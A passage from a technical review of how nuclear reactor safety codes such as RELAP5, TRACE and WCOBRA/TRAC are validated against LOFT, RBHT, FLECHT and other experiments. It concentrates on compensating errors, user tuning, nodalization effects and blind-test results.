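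An average rod should be cooler than the hottest one, so something in the calculation must have raised its temperature. Thompson and Kmetyk thought that excessive decay heat was part of the reason. They used a later version of the code, cycle 18 with some additions, in which the developers had corrected the low decay heat of cycle 14. The correction made the decay heat too high for most of the test. Leaving out the hotter rods lowered the PCT, while the extra decay heat raised it.

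Compensation is suspected here, and the circumstantial evidence is good because both errors are known and have opposite signs. But without a calculation that uses the measured decay heat, nobody can say how much of the 28 K match depends on compensation. Another error lowered the calculated temperature in the upper core. The code did not heat steam above the boiling point until all the water had evaporated, whereas in a real core hot steam and droplets flow together.

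The later part of the calculation was badly wrong. In the experiment, emergency water refilled the vessel and the whole core was cool within 70 seconds. In the calculation, most of this water flowed around the downcomer and out of the break, and the core began to heat up again at about 70 seconds. Comparing only the two peak cladding temperatures would not have revealed that the code had failed to predict the refill.

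Thompson and Kmetyk tried to correct this by dividing the downcomer into two parallel channels and restricting the flow between them. They estimated a dimensionless cross-flow resistance of about 1.5 from the geometry, then raised it to about 100. More emergency water now reached the bottom of the vessel, but steam swept it up through the core and out of the other end of the broken pipe. Although the water took a different path, the system pressure stayed about the same and the PCT fell by only a few degrees. The measured flows at the two ends of the break were too noisy to show clearly which calculation was better.

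### Tuning through user options

Changing the cross-flow resistance from 1.5 to 100 shows how a user can alter a calculation without modifying the code. Such deliberate adjustments are much better documented than compensating errors because the analysts often describe them. Thompson and Kmetyk also tried three directions for the injected emergency water and found that pointing it toward the vessel gave the best results. They selected an option that made steam and water move at the same speed so that the pipe leading to the pumps would clear at the right time. They reported these choices, most of which had little effect on the main results.

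A small adjustment can improve one part of a calculation and damage another. For L3-6, Kmetyk followed a suggestion from Los Alamos and delayed the turbine shutdown by two seconds. This stopped a relief valve from opening too early and brought the steam generator pressure closer to the measurements for the first 600 seconds. An analyst who stopped there would have counted the change as an improvement. Later the pressure fell much too fast because the code mixed cold feedwater with the hot water instead of letting it collect at the bottom of the steam generator. The delay did not correct this error.

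An analyst could easily have hidden the decay heat error in the same test by adjusting the heat loss. The missing decay heat was about 150 kW, and LOFT's measured heat loss to its surroundings was 200 ± 100 kW. Setting the loss to 100 kW, still within the uncertainty, would have made up for two-thirds of the missing heat. The calculated pressure would have agreed better with the measurement, and every input would have seemed defensible. Kmetyk pointed out that adjusting the heat loss could improve the agreement but did not try it, because one calculation of L3-6 took more than 16 hours of computer time.

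The clearest case of tuning is in a Swiss study of LOFT, *Post-Test-Analysis and Nodalization Studies of OECD LOFT Experiment LP-02-6 With RELAP5/MOD2 CY36-02* (Lübbesmeyer, 1992). The code predicted well when the accumulator would run empty, which Lübbesmeyer said was no surprise because he had tuned it. In earlier work on a different LOFT test, LP-LB-1, he had raised the flow resistance of the accumulator line from 13, the value in the original input, to about 125. Using the same value for LP-02-6 is a fair test of whether the adjustment carries over to another experiment with the same pipework, but it provides little evidence about a reactor, whose accumulator lines are different.

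Lübbesmeyer suspected that tuning to LOFT was widespread. Developers had used its results extensively to correct both the codes and the standard division of the facility into cells, so in his view both had become "LOFT-tuned". The record of international assessments makes this plausible. *International Code Assessment and Applications Program* (Schultz, 1993) summarizes 38 comparisons of RELAP5/MOD2 with integral tests or plant events, 18 of which use LOFT. The weaknesses found in the program informed the development of the next version, RELAP5/MOD3, so a later match with LOFT is weaker evidence than a match with a facility the developers had never used. None of this shows how much tuning contributed to any particular agreement.

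### How the choice of cells changed the result

LOFT's operators ran test LP-02-6 in October 1983 to simulate a complete break of a main inlet pipe. Lübbesmeyer calculated the test ten times with RELAP5/MOD2, cycle 36-02. He kept the cells in the core the same and simplified the rest of the system, mainly the pipes, the pressurizer (the tank that controls the system's pressure) and the steam generator. In some runs he also changed how fast the pumps slowed down, how finely the code could divide the rods during reflood, or whether the vessel walls stored heat. The table shows five of the ten runs.

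| Calculation | Cells | PCT | Time of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, hottest thermocouple | – | 1,074 K | 5 s |
| Detailed, pumps slow down too fast | 133 | 1,054 K | 7 s |
| Detailed, measured pump speed | 133 | 1,026 K | 4 s |
| Medium, finer rod divisions in reflood | 101 | 1,066 K | 43 s |
| Same, with reflood option triggered early | 101 | 1,026 K | 4 s |
| Simplest | 74 | 1,050 K | 40 s |

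The choice of cells had little effect on the PCT, which lay between 1,017 and 1,066 K in all ten runs, but the peak came at about 5 seconds in some runs and at 40 seconds or later in others. In the runs with late peaks, the core kept heating up after blowdown, whereas in the experiment the temperatures stayed below 850 K after the first quench. Yet the medium calculation with the late peak came within 8 K of the measured PCT, closer than the run in the next row, which had the peak at the right time.

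Elsewhere in the core the errors were much larger. In the middle of the hot channel, most runs overestimated the cladding temperature by at least 150 K between 20 and 50 seconds. In the outer part of the core, the code missed most of the early heat-up and underestimated the first peak by up to 200 K. It also placed the hottest point 31 inches above the bottom of the core instead of 27.

In LP-02-6 the pumps stayed connected to their flywheels and slowed down gradually. Lübbesmeyer ran one detailed calculation with a coastdown that was too fast and another with the measured pump speed. The correction slightly improved the calculated PCT, from 17 K above the highest average of several thermocouples (1,037 K) to 11 K below it. An average is a fairer comparison than the hottest thermocouple because the hot channel in the calculation represents 219 rods. Comparing this channel with the hottest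 thermocouple makes the fast coastdown appear to compensate for another error, because the correction then moves the PCT from 20 K below the measurement to 48 K below it.

Lübbesmeyer found that a medium number of cells gave the best overall agreement with the measured temperatures. If large cells were the main source of error, the most detailed version should have done best. Errors from the coarser cells may have partly offset errors in the physical models, but the study cannot confirm this because the simplified versions differed in several ways at once and one of the medium runs had its reflood option altered.

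At LOFT, an analyst can try several cell layouts and keep the one that fits, but for a real reactor there is no measured accident to fit. Lübbesmeyer noted that users had only rough rules for choosing the cells. The accuracy of a prediction could therefore depend on the user's experience, which he called unsatisfactory. The CSAU method deals with part of this problem by requiring analysts to use the same cell layout for the plant as for the experiments, but they can still carry over a layout that they chose because it fitted.

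### Making the core rewet early

The most important event in LP-02-6 was the early rewetting first seen at LOFT. Between about 5 and 9 seconds after the break, water flowed into the core from below and quenched its lower part, which stopped the first rise in temperature. RELAP5/MOD2 calculated the quench at the very bottom of the core but reproduced it poorly higher up.

Part of the difficulty was that the code normally calculates heat conduction across a rod but not along it, so a wet section cannot cool the hot section above it by conduction. The reflood option adds conduction along the rod near the quench front and divides the rod into finer slices there. In one run Lübbesmeyer set an external trigger to switch this option on when the water level in a core channel fell below 0.1 m. In the calculations the core was nearly empty about 4 to 7 seconds after the break, so the trigger made the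 option available at about the time the real core began to rewet.

This run gave the best prediction of the early quench. At 27 inches above the bottom of the core, it reproduced both the first peak and the later heat-up almost perfectly, but Lübbesmeyer believed the agreement was a coincidence because it occurred only at that height. Like the other runs, this run failed to predict a second quench, which began at about 14 seconds when water fell back into the core from above.

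He described the trigger as a manipulation, and it shows why tuning can be hard to judge. There is a good physical argument for the trigger, since a quench front did move up the rods during blowdown and the code had a model for quench fronts. But an analyst who knows that the core rewetted at 5 seconds can look for a setting that reproduces that time. To use the same trigger for a plant, the analyst would need evidence from outside LOFT that 0.1 m is the right level. If early rewetting happens in the calculation but not in the plant, the calculated PCT will be too low.

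### What a thermocouple on the outside of a rod measures

The evidence for early rewetting comes from thermocouples on the outer surface of LOFT's cladding. Lübbesmeyer reported doubts about whether these always showed the temperature of the surrounding cladding, because water might strike a thermocouple and cool it before the rod had quenched. He treated the question as unsettled and did not estimate the error.

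A surface thermocouple might also conduct heat away from the cladding or help water to wet it, so that the rod actually cools early. The reading would then be correct for that rod but too low for rods without thermocouples. Lübbesmeyer questions the accuracy of the reading, and his study does not establish that the thermocouples cooled the cladding. Temperatures measured at the center of the fuel could help to distinguish a false reading from real cooling, because they fall only if the rod is losing heat.

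At 27 inches, the first peaks recorded by ten thermocouples in the central bundle also varied widely, from about 930 to 1,070 K. Four of the thermocouples showed extra cycles of heating and quenching, and Lübbesmeyer left them out of the average he compared with the code. This was a sensible way to describe the typical behavior, but it raised the reference temperature, and another analyst could have chosen differently.

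If the thermocouples do read too low, fitting a code to them would build the error into its models. In the worked example, the true cladding temperature is 1,170 K. Suppose the thermocouple reads 1,120 K and the experimenters correctly measure a liquid fraction of 0.10. A developer who fits the closure coefficient A to these data gets about 1,069 W/m²K instead of 1,000, and the code then matches both measurements. When the true liquid fraction falls to 0.05, the fitted code predicts 1,840 K, while the true temperature is 1,940 K. The error doubles from 50 to 100 K, in the unsafe direction.

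Checking the liquid fraction exposed the compensating errors in the original example, but it would not reveal this error, because here the code has the right amount of liquid and the measured temperature is wrong. More tests with the same kind of thermocouple would not help if those thermocouples all read low in the same way. The developer would need a different kind of measurement, such as thermocouples inside the cladding, or a comparison between rods with and without surface instruments.

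## What separate-effects tests can and cannot isolate

Analysts who compared their codes with LOFT could often suspect that errors were cancelling but could rarely tell which models were responsible, because too many models affected the same temperature. Separate-effects tests are the usual remedy. *Verification and validation of the computer codes*, a lecture by Krištof for safety analysts, lists a reduced chance of compensating errors among their advantages. Such tests can also be full size, their boundary conditions are clear, and experimenters can choose instruments to suit one process.

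When the boundary conditions of a separate-effects test are known, the comparison does not depend on the pump, break and steam generator models, so fewer errors can cancel. If one process then dominates, the code can predict the right temperature only if its model of that process is nearly right. Measuring an intermediate quantity such as the void fraction further limits the combinations of errors that could produce the right temperature. A full-size test also removes the need to extrapolate in size.

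### The assumption behind the 1987 validation matrix

In March 1987 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) published a validation matrix, a table that matches accident phenomena with experiments suitable for testing codes. The group that prepared it deliberately favored integral tests. According to *The CSNI Separate Effects Test and Integral Test Facility Matrices* (Aksan, 2007), the group assumed that code developers would already have made enough comparisons with separate-effects data, so later assessors would need to add very little.

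Aksan reports that this proved unrealistic. A model that works for its first application may need refinement when users apply it more widely, so the comparisons have to continue. Most methods for quantifying a code's uncertainty start by assigning an uncertainty to each phenomenon, and this also requires systematic comparisons over a wide range of conditions. For example, Kovtonyuk used FEBA, PERICLES and ACHILLES reflood tests in a doctoral thesis to set ranges for uncertain parameters in two codes.

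The assumption was also weak because developers fit many closure relations to separate-effects data. Comparing a model with the data used to fit it is not validation, so some of the comparisons the 1987 group was counting on would not have qualified.

A new group compiled a separate-effects matrix between 1988 and 1993. The matrix listed 67 phenomena and 187 test facilities, and graded each facility as suitable, partly suitable or unsuitable for testing models of each phenomenon. Krištof puts the number of selected tests at 1,094. Some of the phenomena are hard to separate from the rest of a reactor. The full list ranges from friction between steam and water, which is basic to any two-phase flow, to the clearing of water from the pipes that lead to the pumps, which Aksan calls essentially a system phenomenon.

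### Splitting reflood into parts

The Rod Bundle Heat Transfer (RBHT) facility at Pennsylvania State University, which the NRC began funding in November 1997, is the clearest attempt to design a test that limits compensating errors. The NRC's *Rod Bundle Heat Transfer Test Facility Test Plan and Design* states that the aim is to measure the individual processes that a code models, so that analysts can confirm each model and minimize compensating errors.

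The American FLECHT program had started reflood tests on rod bundles in 1967, but its first tests measured only the total heat transfer and had too few instruments for a mass balance, an account of where all the injected water went. A later series, FLECHT-SEASET, had more instruments, and its analysts tried to divide the total heat transfer into its components. They could identify the components, but the uncertainties were too large to quantify them reliably. When a code disagreed with such a test, nobody could tell which of the code's models was wrong.

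The difficulty is greatest high in the bundle, where the rods are hottest. Heat passes from the cladding to the steam, and from the steam to the droplets, which evaporate and cool it. Some heat also reaches the droplets directly. In simplified form, the heat flux from the cladding is

$$q=E\,h_c\,(T-T_v)+q_r+q_d$$

where T is the cladding temperature and T_v the steam temperature. The coefficient h_c describes convection to steam alone, and E is the factor by which droplets increase it. The last two terms are thermal radiation, q_r, and heat taken by droplets that touch or nearly touch the wall, q_d. The NRC's plan says that droplets can increase convection by up to 100 percent, so E can be as high as 2, and that no suitable model of this effect existed.

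No single term dominates here, so a rod temperature alone cannot test any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the last two terms, that the cladding is at 1,170 K, the steam is at 770 K and E is 1.5. A code that omits the enhancement (E = 1) still gets the right heat flux at the right cladding temperature if its steam is at 570 K, because 1.5 × 400 = 1 × 600. Measuring the steam temperature would reveal the 200 K error.

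RBHT has such thermometers, and its designers also planned to measure the terms in sequence, in what the plan calls a building-block approach. Heating the rods in an evacuated bundle leaves only radiation. Passing steam through the bundle without water gives h_c. Injecting droplets of known size into the steam then shows how much the droplets add. Reflood tests, in which all the processes act together, come last.

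The bundle is a 7 × 7 array with 45 electrically heated rods. The rods have the full heated length of reactor fuel, 3.66 m, and its usual diameter and spacing. Instruments record rod and steam temperatures, pressure differences that indicate the void fraction, and the water and steam that leave the top. A camera with laser lighting photographs droplets between the rods to measure their size and speed.

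### From a ranking to a code model

Entrainment, in which steam tears water loose and carries it upward, is an example of how the designers went from a list of phenomena to a measurement. They first divided the reflooding core into six regions and ranked the processes in each as high, medium or low in importance. Entrainment ranked high at the quench front and in the frothy mixture just above it. The droplets formed there cool the hotter part of the bundle farther up, so an error in their number or size affects the peak cladding temperature.

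To test an entrainment model, the analyst needs to know how much water leaves the froth as droplets and how large and fast they are. The void fraction in the froth climbs from below 0.2 to above 0.99 in about a foot. Earlier bundles had pressure taps one to two feet apart, so a single reading could average over the whole transition. RBHT's taps are three inches apart. Its camera measures the droplets, and a tank collects the water carried out, close to the outlet to keep the delay as short as possible.

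No instrument measures the flow of entrained water at the froth directly. The analysts have to calculate it from the outlet downward. Leaving out the heat and water stored along the way, an energy balance gives the steam flow at height z:

$$W_g(z)=\frac{W_{g,\text{out}}\,(i_{g,\text{out}}-i_f)-Q}{i_g(z)-i_f}$$

W_g is the steam flow, i_g the enthalpy of the steam, i_f the enthalpy of water at the boiling point, and Q the heat that enters the fluid between height z and the outlet. Subtracting W_g from the total flow gives the water flow.

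The balance requires the steam temperature at height z, which is hard to measure because thermocouples in the froth get wet and show the water's boiling point even if the steam around them is hotter. The NRC's plan therefore assumes a steam temperature halfway between the boiling point and the wall temperature, as the FLECHT-SEASET analysts had done. With the wall at 800 K and water boiling at 404 K, the assumed steam temperature is about 600 K. If the steam were really at 404 K, the same balance would give about 19 percent more steam and correspondingly less entrained water. The "measured" entrainment is therefore partly calculated, though the calculation does not depend on the code under test.

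Many codes use a single set of equations for all the liquid, so one average velocity has to represent both the slow water in the froth and the fast droplets above it. The RBHT team preferred COBRA-TF, which treats droplets separately, as COBRA/TRAC does. They thought it less prone to compensating errors because users don't have to adjust two sets of equations to reproduce the behavior of three. Work on droplet models continues in other codes. *Implementation of droplet breakup mode in TRACE* (Al-Yahia, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) describes a droplet breakup model intended to improve reflood predictions.

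### The first 25 reflood tests

The NRC's *RBHT Reflood Heat Transfer Experiments Data and Analysis* covers 25 valid tests from the program's early years. The flooding rate ranged from 2.54 to 15.24 cm/s, the pressure from 138 to 414 kPa, and the initial peak cladding temperature from 1,033 to 1,144 K. About 500 data channels recorded each test.

The experimenters held the heating power constant instead of letting it decline like decay heat. This lengthened the tests by several hundred seconds and kept most of the bundle in nearly steady film boiling, in which a layer of steam separates the liquid from the rods. Slow changes make it easier to relate the heat transfer at one height to the void fraction and steam temperature there. However, holding the power constant also made the tests less like a real accident.

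At low flooding rates, the measured water and steam typically matched the injected water to within five percent. The imbalance was larger at high flooding rates. If a code predicts slightly too much water at the outlet, an analyst therefore has weaker grounds for blaming the entrainment model in a fast test than in a slow one.

### What eight codes predicted

An international project later ran 16 more reflood tests at RBHT, 11 open and five blind, according to the NEA's *Rod Bundle Heat Transfer (RBHT) Project Phase I Summary Report* (2025). Fourteen organizations submitted calculations for each series, using eight codes between them: APROS, ATHLET, CATHARE, CTF (a version of COBRA-TF), MARS-KS, RELAP5, SPACE and TRACE.

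Besides the peak cladding temperature and the time of quenching, the participants compared three fractions of the injected water, all taken at the moment when the most strongly heated height quenched. They are the fraction still in the bundle, M, the fraction carried out as liquid, C, and the fraction that left as steam, S. Since the water has nowhere else to go,

$$M+C+S=1$$

The NEA examined one slow and one fast test from each series in detail, and graded agreement as excellent, good, fair or poor.

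| Test | Peak temperature | Quench time | Water and steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-1, open, 2.5 cm/s | Too high in every TRACE run, generally by over 100 K; better with RELAP5, ATHLET and three-field CATHARE | Mostly too late | Liquid carried out too high, steam and retained water too low, in nearly all codes |
| B-6, blind, 2.5 cm/s | Too high in every TRACE run, too low in every RELAP5 run; good or excellent with ATHLET, MARS-KS, three-field CATHARE and one SPACE run | Fair or better in all runs | Liquid carried out too high in all runs except three-field CATHARE; retained water too low in all |
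| O-3, open, 15 cm/s | Poor or better | TRACE 100–150 s late; RELAP5 and MARS-KS much too early | Liquid carried out too high, steam and retained water too low, in most codes |
| B-1, blind, 10 cm/s | Fair or better | TRACE 100–300 s late; RELAP5 and CATHARE about 100 s early | Liquid carried out too high in TRACE; several other codes better |

The peak temperatures in the fast tests are a weak test of the codes, because the large amount of water cools the rods almost immediately, which makes large errors unlikely. Quench time is harder to predict in these tests, and the codes' predictions were too early in some cases and too late in others.

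Blind test B-6 contains a likely case of compensating errors. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, using MARS-KS, predicted both the peak temperature and the quench time well or excellently. But it overpredicted the liquid leaving the top of the bundle, as nearly all the other participants did, and underpredicted the water left inside, as all of them did. Someone who saw only the temperature and quench results would have concluded that MARS-KS modeled the test correctly.

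The fractions accumulate until the quench, and the temperature can peak well before that, so the code may still have predicted the droplets and steam around the hottest spot correctly at the time of the peak. Alternatively, extra droplets may have produced too much cooling while another error, such as too little steam flow or a heat transfer relation that underpredicts cooling, offset it. Comparing the code with the steam temperatures and droplets measured at the time of the peak could help to decide between these explanations.

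In the open test O-3, two errors cancelled. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, using SPACE, calculated too little water leaving as liquid and too much leaving as steam, but calculated the retained water well. Since these three fractions add up to one, the liquid and steam errors must have been nearly equal and opposite. Measuring only the weight of water in the bundle would not have revealed them.

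Separate equations for droplets did not guarantee a better prediction. The French atomic energy commission, CEA, ran CATHARE with and without them, using the same number of cells. In O-1 the three-field version, which has them, was among the most accurate calculations for temperature, quench time and the split between water and steam. In B-6 it still predicted the temperature well but carried out too little liquid instead of too much. In B-1 the two-field version, which lacks them, was among those with the better water balance. CTF, which also has a droplet field, overpredicted the peak temperature in O-1.

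The results also depended on the user, even though the boundary conditions were known. The 17 open calculations divided the heated length into 15 to 84 cells, and nine of them left out heat losses to the surroundings. Different users of the same code got widely different temperatures and quench times. The NEA called this user effect a major uncertainty.

### Were the blind predictions worse?

If participants had tuned their calculations to the open tests, we would expect accuracy to fall in the blind ones. The detailed comparisons do not show a clear fall. In the slow tests, TRACE's predictions of peak temperature improved from generally poor in the open tests to between poor and fair in the blind ones, and the predictions of quench time also improved. In the fast tests, the temperature predictions were again slightly better in the blind tests, but TRACE's largest error in quench time doubled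 from 150 to 300 seconds.

This comparison is loose. B-6 had a higher pressure than O-1, and its water entered 30 K below the boiling point instead of 10 K. Participants had found tests with water close to boiling the hardest to simulate, so B-6 may have been easier. The set of submissions also changed, because some teams took part in only one series and others submitted additional versions of their models for the second.

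The blind tests were also fairly close to what the participants already knew. *Toward a Better Understanding of Reflood Thermal Hydraulics* (Bajorek, Lowery and colleagues, 2025) confirms that participants received only the initial and boundary conditions for these tests. But they had already seen data from 11 open tests in the same bundle, and the NEA sometimes calls the series "semi-blind". B-1, at 10 cm/s, lay between open tests at 5 and 15 cm/s with the same pressure and inlet temperature, and the NEA expected any calibration to the open data to help there. B-6 was a better test of extrapolation because every open test had used a lower pressure.

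Participants in the open series had the measurements and still got many of them badly wrong, so most evidently did not adjust their models until everything fitted. The codes overpredicted the amount of liquid carried out in this series and again in the blind series. Because this error persisted across different codes, users and test conditions, it probably comes from the way the codes model entrainment, which is the cause the NEA suggests. Since codes can share an error, agreement between several of them is weak evidence that any of them is right.

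Twelve participants calculated uncertainty bands for their blind predictions, generally from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In numerous cases the measured value fell outside the band, often for the liquid carried out. The NEA says this may be because the codes' models are deficient, or because the participants varied the wrong parameters or chose the wrong ranges for them. An analyst should worry if the bands cover the measured peak temperature but not the liquid carried out, because another error may be compensating for an error in entrainment.

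### The right total flow with the wrong mixture

Jin, Cheung and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at this error in *Numerical Codes Validation of Liquid Droplet Entrainment During Reflood*. They modeled the RBHT bundle in TRACE and COBRA-TF and compared the calculated outlet flows with the measurements. Both codes captured the total flow of water and steam out of the bundle, but they tended to carry too much liquid as droplets and produce too little steam.

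The match in total flow out of the bundle is weaker evidence for the codes than it seems. The experimenters set the inflow and the codes conserve mass, so the calculated outflow must equal the inflow minus whatever accumulates in the bundle. A code that fills the bundle at about the right rate will therefore get the total right even if it models the droplets incorrectly.

The mixture of steam and liquid matters because evaporation takes a lot of heat. Suppose 0.10 kg leaves the bundle each second, roughly the amount that enters at 2.5 cm/s, and half of it is steam. A code that predicts the same total but only 0.04 kg/s of steam evaporates 0.01 kg/s too little. Evaporating a kilogram of water at RBHT's usual test pressure takes about 2.2 megajoules, so 22 kW of heat is left over in the calculation. That is 15 percent of the 144 kW that the rods received in most of the slow tests. To carry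 all of this heat away, the steam would have to leave about 260 K hotter. Otherwise some of the heat stays in the rods and the housing.

Hotter steam cools the rods less, so this error on its own would tend to raise the calculated peak temperature. The extra droplets would tend to lower it, since they increase convection and absorb radiation. Jin and colleagues say only that the deficiencies may bias the peak temperature, and the direction of any bias can't be determined without knowing which effect is stronger.

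A rod-bundle test is thus a small integral test. It has no pumps or break, but the froth, droplets, steam, rods and spacer grids (the metal frames that hold the rods apart) interact, and errors in their models can compensate for one another just as they can in a model of a whole reactor. COBRA-TF's separate droplet equations did not prevent this. Measuring water and steam separately at the outlet exposed the error.

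Researchers now also use the RBHT data to build replacements for existing entrainment models. In *Evaluation of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Liquid Entrainment During Reflood Transient*, Jin, Cheung and colleagues (2026) turned to machine learning because most existing models are empirical correlations. Jin and colleagues wrote in an earlier version that these correlations typically predict too many droplets.

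Separate-effects tests can also hide compensating errors. *Independent Assessment of TRAC-PF1 (Version 7.0), RELAP5/MOD1 (Cycle 14), and TRAC-BD1* (Saha, Jo and colleagues, Brookhaven National Laboratory, 1985) compared three codes with a series of these tests. In one test, releasing the pressure in a large vessel of hot water made the water boil and swell. RELAP5/MOD1 gave reasonable values for the average void fraction, the rising level and the flow out of the vessel. But its pressure was too low and its void fraction varied irregularly with height, so the reasonable average concealed errors at individual heights.

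Saha and colleagues also found that analysts can tune codes to separate-effects tests. To predict the maximum flow through short nozzles well, users of RELAP5/MOD1 seemed to have to model the nozzle as a change of area with no volume, although a real nozzle has volume. In another test, one friction option in TRAC-PF1 gave a flow 15 to 22 percent too high and the other gave one 5 to 12 percent too low, so an analyst who had seen the result could pick the second option because it was closer.

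### Processes that experimenters cannot run alone

The building-block tests can isolate a process only if experimenters can run it without the others. They can test radiation without steam, and steam without droplets, but they cannot add droplets that speed up convection without some of them touching the wall. The NRC's plan acknowledges that these two effects may overlap so much that analysts would count the same heat twice, and that RBHT cannot measure the wall contact separately. E and q_d therefore cannot be separated in the heat flux equation, and an error in one can offset an error in the other.

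The coefficient for heat transfer from steam to droplets is similarly hard to isolate. The heat transferred equals this coefficient times the surface area of the droplets times the temperature difference, and measuring how much water evaporates fixes only the product of coefficient and area. Above the froth, analysts can separate the two by using photographs to count and size the droplets, which gives the area. This estimate is imperfect because the photographs show only the gaps between rods and miss the droplets behind them. In the froth there are no distinct droplets to count, so analysts have to estimate the area from high-speed film or assume a coefficient.

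### Geometry, materials and scale

A code that succeeds in a simple geometry may fail in a more complicated one. Saha and colleagues tested how well TRAC-PF1 predicted the point at which rising steam stops water from draining down a tube, which matters for emergency water injected above a core. The code agreed well with measurements in a single tube 2.54 cm wide, but it could not produce a stable solution for three such tubes side by side. Unlike a single tube, several tubes allow steam to rise through one while water drains through another. The code also behaved anomalously for pipes about 15 cm wide, because its closure relation for the drag between steam and water had discontinuities.

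RBHT uses a bundle with realistic spacing and grids to avoid the first of these problems, but the bundle is full size only in length. A metal housing surrounds its 49 rod positions, whereas a fuel assembly in a pressurized water reactor has other assemblies next to it. The hot rods radiate heat to the housing, and the NRC's scaling analysis estimated that this could make the nine innermost rods up to about 250 °F (139 K) cooler than in a bundle without one. Enlarging the design from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 rods had already reduced the distortion considerably, and enlarging it further would have brought diminishing returns for the cost.

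A code can account for the housing if the analyst models it, but then an error in the calculated radiation can compensate for an error in the calculated steam cooling. CEA left the housing out of both its open calculations. The housing also releases stored heat as it quenches, which boils additional water.

RBHT's rods also differ from a reactor's, with Inconel cladding around boron nitride instead of zirconium alloy around uranium oxide. According to the plan, their average heat capacities are close enough for both kinds of rod to quench in about the same time from the same temperature. But zirconium alloy cladding tends to rewet at a higher temperature than Inconel. If a developer fits the rewetting temperature to RBHT and applies it to a reactor, the code will probably predict quenching too late. This pessimistic error could hide an optimistic one elsewhere.

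### Gaps in the tested range

Tests for the 1993 matrix were chosen according to the range of available experiments, and Aksan notes that the group knew this range did not always cover plant conditions. RBHT had a similar gap at first. According to the NRC's plan, the flooding rate in most reactor calculations is typically 2.54 cm/s or less after an initial surge. The lowest rate in the 25 early tests was also 2.54 cm/s, so they covered the upper edge of the most relevant conditions and a wide range of faster flooding.

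The international project used a lower flooding rate in one test, 0.5 cm/s, which the NEA believes may be the slowest in any rod bundle. The bundle took about 1,600 seconds to quench. Steam still carried droplets out, which the NEA lists as a new finding. Its report recommends more experiments at low flooding rates, where the peak temperature is highest and hardest to predict.

New conditions may also explain why some codes performed unexpectedly badly. Unlike RBHT, most earlier reflood experiments let the power decline and did not concentrate it near the top of the rods. The NEA suggests that these differences produced conditions under which the codes had not been tested. If so, their good results on the older tests were weaker evidence for the underlying models than they seemed.

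The flooding rate in a plant depends on the whole circuit, so RBHT's operators could only imitate an unsteady supply. In two tests they made the flow oscillate around an average of 2.5 cm/s. More liquid left the bundle and the rods quenched later than with a steady flow at the same rate. Integral tests are needed to check whether a code calculates the right oscillations for a reactor.

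## Audits and expert reviews that looked for compensating errors

Even with experimental measurements, someone has to search each code for errors that cancel. Westinghouse did this in 1995 for WCOBRA/TRAC, its version of COBRA/TRAC, which it wanted to use for best-estimate analyses of large-break LOCAs. The NRC asked the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory to review the whole method. *Westinghouse Code Qualification Document for Best Estimate Loss of Coolant Accident Analysis* (Fineman, Atwood and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors that offset each other and explains how Westinghouse dealt with them.

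The NRC's guidance gave Westinghouse a reason to look for compensating errors. In Regulatory Guide 1.157, its 1989 guide to best-estimate calculations, the NRC asks applicants to check for these errors by evaluating the uncertainty in other important quantities as well as the PCT.

Westinghouse looked for compensating errors in three areas: heat transfer from dry rods, the condensation and bypass of emergency water, and the movement of water and steam during and after blowdown.

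### Film boiling and rewetting

Westinghouse checked for compensating errors using two high-pressure film-boiling tests from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The calculated peak temperatures were accurate or slightly low, and so was the calculated steam superheat (how far the steam's temperature was above the boiling point). Westinghouse and the reviewers took this as evidence against compensating errors, which would have been likely if the peak temperature had been accurate but the superheat badly wrong. The evidence is limited because the superheat was not measured directly, and Westinghouse acknowledged that the estimates it used for comparison could be quite uncertain.

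Single-tube tests from the Idaho laboratory showed that WCOBRA/TRAC overestimated the heat transfer, and that the error grew as the steam's Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent the flow is, fell below 10,000. Turbulence throws droplets against the wall, but the code did not reduce their cooling effect when the turbulence weakened. Westinghouse argued that during blowdown the Reynolds number is above 10,000 and droplets contribute little of the heat transfer. The reviewers agreed that the error was not serious.

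The calculations of the G-1 blowdown tests contained two errors that clearly offset each other. The calculated steam was too hot, so the rods cooled too slowly. But the code also let the rods rewet at too high a temperature, so they did not have to cool as far before rewetting. As a result, the calculated boundary between wet and dry cladding appeared to be in the right place in some of the tests.

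In a hypothetical example, the cladding starts at 1,000 K, cools by 10 K per second and rewets at 700 K, which takes 30 seconds. A code that predicts cooling of 7 K per second and rewetting at 790 K also gives 30 seconds, because the two errors cancel. If the cladding starts at 1,200 K instead, the true time is 50 seconds and the code gives about 59. If it starts at 900 K, the true time is 20 seconds and the code gives about 16, which is too optimistic.

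Westinghouse dealt with the two errors separately. It removed the effect of the overheated steam from the comparisons it used to set the range of blowdown heat transfer, and it used a low value for the rewetting temperature when calculating the hottest spot on a rod. The reviewers accepted this approach because it addressed both causes and made the method more conservative.

### Too many droplets in two kinds of reflood test

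WCOBRA/TRAC overestimated how many droplets were carried up through the core during reflood, and the effect on the PCT depended on the kind of test. Westinghouse examined three FLECHT-SEASET tests, in which the experimenters set the flooding rate. At 0.97 inches (2.5 cm) per second, the calculated PCT and steam temperature were both too low.

Besides producing too many droplets, the code transferred too little heat to the steam just above the quench front. Its heat transfer relations assumed fully developed flow, but in the test the quench front stirred up the steam. Both errors made the calculated steam too cool higher in the bundle, so it cooled the rods too much. The reviewers did not count the errors as compensating because both lowered the PCT.

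Instead of correcting the models, Westinghouse derived a correction factor from the forced reflood tests,

$$m=\frac{h_{\text{measured}}}{h_{\text{calculated}}}$$

where h is the heat transfer coefficient. Its plant calculations multiply the calculated coefficient by values of m from the range found in the tests. The average is below 1, so the factor usually reduces the cooling.

Test 62 in Japan's Cylindrical Core Test Facility (CCTF) gave the opposite result, with a calculated PCT that was much too high. In this test, gravity drove the water into the core, as in a reactor, and the flooding rate depended on the water level in the downcomer and the resistance of the circuit. Too many droplets again left the core in the calculation, and this added to steam binding, which slowed the flooding.

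The excessive steam binding raised the calculated temperature and so masked the code's tendency to cool the rods too well. Deriving m from this test would have given values above 1, which would have added cooling to a model that already overpredicted it. Westinghouse therefore left gravity-driven tests out of the data for m. It also took no credit for the extra steam binding, which the reviewers expected to make the plant calculations conservative.

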